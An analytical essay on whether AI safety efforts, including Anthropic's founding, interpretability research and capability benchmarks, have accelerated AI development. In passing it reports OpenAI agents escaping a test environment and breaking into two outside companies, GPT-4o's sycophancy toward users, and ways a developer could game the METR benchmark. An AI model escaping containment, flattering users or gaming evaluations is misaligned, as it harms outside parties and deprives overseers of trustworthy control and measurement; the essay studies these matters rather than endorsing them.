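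The grant may have helped OpenAI more as an endorsement than as funding. A comment on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says that OpenAI didn't need the money, and that Altman's attitude was closer to inviting Open Philanthropy along than to selling a board seat. If so, the $30 million itself caused little acceleration. But *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a 2017 blog post, had already argued that if OpenAI wasn't getting a meaningful amount of money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously endorsement as a safety project. By the blogger's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

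The endorsement may have helped OpenAI recruit people who would otherwise have hesitated to work there, but nobody has measured this. The benefit is just as hard to measure. According to the comment defending the grant, Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is hard to establish what difference any board member makes. The board as a whole turned out to have less power than its formal position suggested. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board took him back within five days.

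### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic's best evidence that it behaved differently is that it held back the first version of its model Claude. It trained that version in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reason: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company began offering Claude to customers once the gap between the model and public systems had narrowed.

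If Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, holding it back delayed the boom by six to eight months at most. By holding it back, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market, which is much stronger evidence than a statement of values.

But Anthropic's existence also seems to have sped up OpenAI's work. Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. So Anthropic may have held back its own product while causing OpenAI to release one sooner. It is hard to say which effect was larger, because OpenAI was already working on chatbots and would have released one at some point.

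Anthropic's policy in 2022 was to avoid going first, which slows the field only until someone else goes first. Amodei had said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other companies', but should stay reasonably close to the best. Some early investors and staff came to believe that it would never push the frontier, though it seems not to have explicitly promised that in public. In 2023 a sympathetic reader of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* called its worldview cogent and said the most important disagreement was over how much the plan would speed up the race.

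That concern was reasonable. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. In July Claude could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. Claude 3 Opus followed in March 2024 and became popular with programmers, and in October Anthropic released an early agent that could operate a computer. By April 2026 investors valued the company at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI.

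Anthropic has still held back some models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, it disclosed that month that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The disclosure pushed a reluctant Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. This supports the claim that governments listen to frontier companies, although the administration listened because Anthropic had built something alarming.

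### Did rivals copy its safety policies?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training or delay releases if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. It hoped that competitors would adopt similar rules and that governments would eventually turn them into law.

Anthropic's competitors later adopted similar rules. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. This order is consistent with their copying Anthropic but doesn't prove it. The evaluation group that became METR had been promoting the idea to several companies, and the British government had asked developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably led more companies to adopt such policies, or led them to do so sooner, but there is no good evidence on how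 much difference it made.

The policies then got weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it now promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This makes some sense, because a company that is well ahead can pause without letting a less careful competitor overtake it. But the promise lapses in a close race, which is when models of AI races predict the most danger.

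Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. The economic models suggest that it could help, though it may hurt the company commercially and be much less effective than a common rule. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, rivals in the 2026 model also slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule for all three would bring.

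Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at dangerous levels of capability. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic still came first in their safety ranking, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Anthropic is therefore only slightly ahead of its main competitors in the ranking. The ranking can't show whether Anthropic has made its rivals more careful, because that would require a comparison with how the industry would have developed without it.

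Anthropic did keep one costly commitment in February 2026. It refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left much more room for military use. The episode shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up money and influence for a principle, and that a competitor can quickly replace it.

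### "Moderate accelerationists"

A long critique published in 2025 argues that Anthropic's founders talked about putting safety first but acted as "moderate accelerationists". It covers their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and their decision to leave. Hao quotes one of the people who left as saying that scaling laws put them "on a clock", so the founders wanted to start quickly, before training a competitive model became too expensive. The critic objects that people who wanted AI to develop slowly shouldn't have been hurrying to join the race.

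The critic also complains that Anthropic lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a proposed safety law in California. Anthropic later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Another complaint is that people chosen for their experience in building technology companies came to dominate Anthropic's board. The critic agrees that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but still considers its releases reckless.

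This is a reasonable account of how the founders contributed to the race, but the critic also claims that scaling GPT and founding Anthropic each did so much damage that nothing else could make up for it. That claim depends on judging Anthropic's technical safety research to be worth almost nothing, which the critic does because they think controlling AGI is probably impossible. This sets *a* close to zero in the break-even formula. Someone who thinks the research has some chance of preventing a catastrophe could accept every date and quotation in the critique and still disagree that the net effect was harmful.

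The critique also barely covers what would have happened without Anthropic. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant said that founding OpenAI was a mistake in retrospect but founding Anthropic was a good choice. They trusted Anthropic's leaders more than OpenAI's, and thought that merging the two would do little to slow the race because other competitors would remain. Another replied that anyone trying to end the race would find one company easier to stop than two. They added that with two competitors instead of three, each is more likely to win and so has more reason to invest in safety, which *Racing to the Precipice* also predicts.

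### Calls for restraint in 2026

Defenders of Anthropic also argue that a company led by people who fear AGI will support a slowdown when one is needed. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. Axios reports that over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development.

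Anthropic can't take all the credit, because OpenAI moved in the same direction. Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the petition and that he had told White House officials of the "need" to slow down. His tone changed after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into two outside companies. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

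The same article describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said of his employer and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Senior staff in few industries talk about their own products like this, and a company run by people who had never worried about AGI might have been much less open.

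However, asking for a rule is easier than following one. In the 2026 race model, firms that are racing hard can benefit from common limits, because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies needn't be public-spirited to ask for such rules. Their requests are therefore weak evidence of good motives. They could still be useful, but less so if a company opposes such rules elsewhere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

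The US government listened but didn't agree to a slowdown. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it leaves every lab with the same incentive to race. In his model, a fivefold increase in each lab's share of computing for safety reduces the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

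OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and is another form of the loss in the scaling laws.

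Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be bad because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text, and it weakens the reassurance that comes from training models on human writing first.

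Kaplan led the work on scaling laws in 2020, so he knows the measure as well as anyone, and his objections look sound, but they leave the industry without an agreed limit. They are probably not just a competitor's attempt to avoid a rule, since they came with published figures and an offer to collaborate. The exchange is the best support so far for the idea that safety-minded companies can help slow AI development, because the two leading rivals were discussing a limit on capability itself.

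Neither company has yet slowed down under such an agreement, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and late 2025. If the proposals lead to a binding limit that the industry would otherwise have resisted, they could outweigh years of acceleration. If not, the main benefits of founding these companies will be their safety research and whatever caution they showed.

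## Interpretability research and better model design

Much of Anthropic's safety research is *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models. Even a model's developers can't tell from its parameters why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer a model's calculations step by step, partly in the hope of catching a model that is deceiving people while its behaviour looks fine.

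Interpretability research could speed up AI even though it produces no new models or products. It could show designers why good models work, and so suggest better training methods or a better *architecture* (the basic plan of a model's calculations). It could also make faults in models easier to find and fix, including faults unrelated to safety. The best-documented case is an architecture called H3, which a group based mostly at Stanford designed in 2022 with some help from a discovery at Anthropic.

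### Induction heads

Most language models are *transformers*. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use a mechanism called *attention* to bring in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which pick out different information.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the model is predicting the next token. An *induction head* makes "sat" more likely, because "sat" came after "cat" last time. This takes two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came just before. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head looks for an earlier position that came right after "cat", finds "sat", and raises the probability of "sat". The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random string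 that wasn't in the training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They studied 34 transformers during training. In-context learning improved sharply when induction heads formed, and when the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers made clear that the evidence for large models was only correlational.

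Later work supports the claim for small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled every induction head in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance, and disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

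Olsson and colleagues had safety reasons for this work. They thought that understanding a model's internal structure could help people fix current safety problems and anticipate future ones. They were also interested in the sudden appearance of induction heads because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

### How H3 used the discovery

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A *state space model* instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each token:

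*new memory = A × old memory + B × token*

where training sets *A* and *B*. Doubling the length of the text only roughly doubles the work. In 2022, though, state space models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) gave small models two toy tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In one, named after induction heads, the model had to give the token that had followed a special marker earlier in the string. In the other, *associative recall*, it had to complete strings such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the right answer is 2. The pairs change from string to string, so a model can't memorize them during training.

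Existing state space models struggled with both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were bad at storing a token that follows a particular event and at comparing tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both, using two state space models and some multiplication:

*output = Q × store(shift(K) × V)*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformations of the current token, *shift* delays its input by one token, and *store* accumulates its inputs. In the example, when the model reads the first 2, *shift(K)* indicates that the previous token was "a". Multiplying by it puts the 2 in the part of the store reserved for "a". When "a" appears again at the end, *Q* retrieves the 2.

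The table shows how two-layer models did on the toy tasks and how well models with about 125 million parameters predicted text from the web, measured by perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
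| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 performed almost as well as the transformer, and a hybrid with two attention layers performed better. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which predicted text better than transformers of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

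The last column, however, makes H3's design look less important. Gated State Spaces did worst on both toy tasks, and without attention its perplexity was three points worse than H3's. With two attention layers, it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. The large models that later came out of this research are hybrids.

### From H3 to Nemotron

Several of the same researchers soon produced a successor. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) added harder toy tasks to what they called "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" and used them to choose between designs. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters needed about 20% less computing to match a transformer of the same size. The saving was negligible for the smaller models they tested.

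In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let the memory update depend on the token being read, so that the model could store what mattered and ignore the rest. They wrote that this design built on intuition from toy tasks, including induction heads. A Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

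A 2023 forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, brought H3 to the attention of many people in AI safety. Its author thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. That prediction now looks wrong, at least for hybrids that combine it with attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which use only part of the network for each token), with a few attention layers. The largest has 550 billion parameters, and according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) it generates text five times as fast as other leading open models with about the same accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that by October 2026 a smaller relative could handle a million tokens at once.

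Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Mamba-3* that large hybrids from several developers, not just Nvidia, have brought Mamba-2 and similar layers into the mainstream. Attention remains in use because it is still better at tasks that depend on exact retrieval, according to a survey by Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything descended from H3.

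### How much credit interpretability deserves

H3's designers, Fu, Dao and colleagues, wrote in a 2023 blog post, *H3*, that recent work on "the mechanistic basis behind in-context learning" had inspired their toy tasks. They acknowledged a more specific link in the appendix to their paper, where they sketched how a two-layer transformer could solve associative recall and credited Olsson and colleagues for the idea. The first layer in that sketch gives each position the token before it, which is also what *shift* does in H3.

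But most of the paper's ideas came from elsewhere. It takes associative recall from a 2016 machine learning paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. In a podcast interview, Arize AI's *Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) and Language Modeling with State Space Models*, Tri Dao traced state space models to control theory in the 1960s and the multiplication to recurrent networks that long predate transformers. Dan Fu said they used toy tasks because these run in minutes, whereas the obvious test, training a big model for a week, was more than a couple of graduate students could afford. Neither mentioned Anthropic's work in the interview.

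The history of the *shift* component also suggests that interpretability wasn't essential, because engineers already had a common tool for looking one token back. Gu and Dao describe the component as a standard local convolution, which mixes each token with its recent neighbours. People later came to think that recurrent language models needed one. Lahoti and colleagues found in 2026 that Mamba-3 could do without it, but the model's new update rule also takes in the previous token, so looking one token back was evidently useful.

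Without Anthropic's paper, the Stanford group would still have known that attention could solve associative recall and state space models couldn't. Induction heads gave them a second task and a clear picture of how attention succeeds, which probably saved some time. If the paper brought this whole line of models forward by three months, and the line accounts for 5% of the pace of AI progress, the total acceleration would be 0.15 months, or four to five days. At the illustrative 0.1 percentage points of risk per lost month, the research would need to cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.015 points to offset this. The three months and the 5% are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for H3's effect to come close to the estimates for ChatGPT.

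### Attention sinks, outliers and debugging

People who want to show that interpretability is useful give it more credit. Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models" and named H3 as an example. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) also credits the study of attention sinks and outlier values with many fundamental improvements.

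An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention even when it is irrelevant. The weights in an attention head have to add up to one, so the head must put weight on some token even when none is useful. This explained why models broke down when engineers tried to save memory on long texts by discarding the oldest tokens. Keeping the first few tokens largely fixed the problem.

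*Outlier values* are a few internal values in a model that are far larger than the rest, and they make the model harder to compress. Suppose most values lie between −1 and 1 but one is 60. If a developer saves memory by rounding every value to one of 256 evenly spaced levels between −60 and 60, the levels are about 0.47 apart, and all the ordinary values are rounded to just five of them. Storing the outliers separately preserves much more detail.

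These findings make models cheaper to run, which is a capabilities gain. But Potts uses "interpretability" broadly, to include informal analysis by engineers who were just trying to improve their models. His other examples include a 2013 study by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who examined how an image classifier worked and used what they learned to find a better one. That was well before interpretability became a major part of AI safety. Interpretability as Potts defines it has produced many capabilities gains, but safety researchers can be praised or blamed for far fewer of them. Potts would like more such gains, and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

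There is less evidence that interpretability has made models much easier to debug. Potts discusses the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find the circuit responsible. If interpretability had been a powerful debugging tool by then, this would have been an obvious time to use it.

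Researchers can sometimes change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. In *activation addition*, they find a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait, then add or subtract it while the model is running. One participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* called this the only new alignment method they knew of that had come from interpretability. Another pointed to a similar method inspired by research on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Adjusting traits this way could make a model more honest, but also make a product more appealing.

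### Whether a small effect means the work is safe

The participant who praised activation addition also thought that interpretability as a whole seemed "net-bad". They argued that any insight into models can serve either capabilities or alignment, and that most uses will be for capabilities because that research is easier and employs far more people. They believed that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities already greatly outnumbered those using it for alignment.

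As someone else in the discussion noticed, counting papers doesn't settle this. Another way to make models more capable may hardly help if there are many others, but a single workable way to align them could be hugely valuable if such methods are hard to find. This is the replaceability argument again, but here there is good reason to apply it more to the harm than to the benefit. A company with twenty promising ideas for a faster model loses little if it never hears of the twenty-first. However, this reply depends on interpretability supplying a workable method, and so far it has mostly supplied partial ones.

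The critic wanted researchers to focus on what models value, because those findings would be less useful to people building more capable models. Others replied that broad research could help with dangers nobody had thought to look for. Both points seem right. Anthropic's work on induction heads was among the broadest interpretability research, and it helped designers of rival architectures.

Defenders of the field mostly point to its record. One said that researchers had credited interpretability with capability gains before, but knew of none that had lasted as models grew. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now because a model with 550 billion parameters uses Mamba layers, even if induction heads contributed only a little to them. The same defender also warned that, because so few advances last, each case is weak evidence and a single lasting advance could have a very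 large effect. Another defender, who works on interpretability, thought the field was still far from dangerous and that persuading capabilities researchers to switch to it would be a clear gain.

Interpretability has done little for safety so far, either. Potts calls it one of his favourite areas of research, yet he says it has "not really come close" to making AI safer and that he has no success story to point to. In the break-even formula, both the direct cut in risk and the months of acceleration have been small. That limits how much harm the field can have done so far, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if the research succeeded.

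Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in 2023 in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability and guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a strategic difference, they would stumble on serious capability gains before interpretability "saves us". He concluded that they would at some point have to keep some of their work private.

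Someone replying to Soares accepted that good interpretability tools would probably speed up AI, but still preferred a future in which capabilities arrived six months sooner and everyone could look inside their models fairly easily, and did so to improve them. At 0.1 points of risk per month, the tools would have to cut the risk by 0.6 points to make up for the six months. That is forty times what the H3 estimate requires, but it isn't absurd for tools that could reliably expose a deceptive model.

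Another reader gave a reason the danger might grow even without a breakthrough. Most progress in AI design has come from trying changes and seeing what works, which gets more expensive as models get larger. Developers may then look harder for insights into what to try. In a small example of this, H3's designers turned to toy tasks because they couldn't afford many large experiments.

The order Soares predicts isn't inevitable. Detecting that a model is lying might only require recognizing one kind of internal state, while improving its design requires knowing which of many possible changes would help. AI developers have also made enormous progress with little help from interpretability, so they may have less to gain from it than safety researchers do. But the history of induction heads fits his prediction better than the optimistic one. Anthropic published its findings in March 2022, and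 by the end of December H3's designers had used them to build a better language model. Nobody in these debates has named a safety method that came from the same discovery as quickly.

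## Capability tests and safety benchmarks

Other safety researchers study models from the outside, by giving them tasks and measuring how well they do. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Safety groups build benchmarks partly to find out before a model's release whether it has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. They also want to support rules. For example, a company that promises to pause at a dangerous level of capability needs some way to tell when a model has reached it.

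But developers can use the same tests to make models more capable. If they can run a test whenever they like, they can try many changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score. When a computer can check the answers, similar tasks also work well for reinforcement learning.

A high score is also good publicity. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, led the creation of MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and AI companies reported their models' scores on it for years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because they had stopped rising, as Understanding AI suggests.

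### FrontierMath

The research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written its problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished. Models solved less than 2% at the time. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

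Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath hadn't known that OpenAI funded it. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or use online editors, so that the questions wouldn't leak to AI companies. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that contributors should have been able to consider the funding when deciding whether to help.

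Epoch described the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still finalizing and for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

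Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI. It asked before the November announcement and got an answer shortly before o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in the discussion of the LessWrong post and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. The contract allowed Epoch to tell all the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but it told only some of them.

Whether FrontierMath was safety work is debatable. Epoch said its mission was to help the AI community and the public understand what AI can do, which isn't quite the same as reducing the danger. But one critic thought that some contributors had probably meant to help build a warning system, and had instead given OpenAI an unusually good metric to optimize.

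### Whether access affected training

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One critic told Epoch to get this in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders would struggle to check it and developers often train on test material without noticing. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed o3's score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until testing the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark.

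A holdout of 50 problems could expose only fairly blatant cheating. Suppose a model solves 26% of 250 shared problems but only 14% of the 50 held-out ones. If the two sets are equally hard, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 14.

OpenAI could also benefit without training on the problems. According to one commenter, most capability gains come from trying design changes on small models, and a company that holds the problems can test each one. If Epoch had kept the problems and graded only finished models, OpenAI would have learned how good its models were but not much about how to improve them. OpenAI itself ran the benchmark on o3, but it isn't publicly known whether it also used the benchmark to choose between designs.

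At first, though, FrontierMath would have been a poor way to test design changes on small models. A model that solves 2% of 250 problems gets five right, so a change that helped it solve 50% more would add only two or three correct answers, which could easily be luck. The benchmark became more useful once models could solve a quarter of the problems.

The harm is also limited because OpenAI could have replaced FrontierMath. A commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the test had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily have paid to mathematicians directly. If Epoch had refused the contract, OpenAI would probably have had a similar test within months. One maths test can also account for only a small part of the pace of AI progress. These points make the acceleration look small, but they don't excuse misleading the contributors, some of whom would apparently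 have refused to take part.

One participant defended FrontierMath as good in expectation because they thought the benefit of informing the world outweighed the harm from accelerating AI. They also thought that the speed of the final transition to powerful AI matters more than its date, and that FrontierMath had no clear effect on that speed. Their critic agreed about the transition but thought the information would do little good unless Epoch also talked publicly about the risks.

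### METR's time horizons

The evaluation group METR has produced the best-known measure of AI progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then gave AI models the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

*chance of success = σ(b × log₂(h / t))*

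Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again turns any number into a probability. The model's *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 46 minutes.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long o3 could work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that its human testers were more like new hires than staff who know a project well, and that real jobs are messier than its tasks. By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

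The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The chart is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a ranking of products.

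The chart is famous, but there is little public evidence that companies train their models to score well on it or that investors rely on it. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could train for it quite easily. METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks. Only six of the tasks it used to test one Claude model took people between two and four hours, and most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, so training on such contests would raise the score. Doing so would mislead people about AI progress more than it would speed up that progress, although it would also make the model better at hacking.

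OpenAI and Google have at least adopted this way of reporting progress, and now publish time horizons for real work inside their companies (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). At 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. It would be odd for the companies to publish such shorter horizons if they mainly wanted a selling point.

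METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are slow and expensive to score because people have to judge the answers. This also makes them harder for developers to use as a training signal than FrontierMath, where a computer can mark every answer.

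### Safety scores that rise with capability

FrontierMath and METR's chart openly measure capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that some benchmarks presented as safety tests largely measure capabilities too. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used a standard method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, so they used each model's value on it as a general *capabilities score*.

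Finally, they compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking by this score and, separately, by the amount of computing used in training. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. All the safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training computing |
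|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used to study supervision of AI | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination | 0.33 | 0.34 |
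| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so several safety benchmarks correlated with general capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capabilities, and recommended reporting this correlation for new benchmarks.

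A high correlation means that models that do well on general tests also tend to do well on TruthfulQA. That would be true even if no developer had ever used TruthfulQA to improve a model, so the correlation doesn't show that the benchmark speeds up AI. But it does mean that a company can expect a better TruthfulQA score from training a larger model in the usual way, with no safety research, so a rising score is poor evidence of differential progress.

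The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure of calibration, the *Brier score*, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose model A says 50% every time and is right half the time, while model B says 90% every time and is right 80% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, but B gets the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.25, because the formula also rewards getting more answers right. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

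Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a safety method on one fixed model, since its general capabilities stay roughly the same. Ren and colleagues replied that people tend to drop norms like this once a benchmark becomes popular. GPQA's history partly supports them. Its creators made it for experiments on how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do, but by 2026 researchers were using it as a standard measure of capability.

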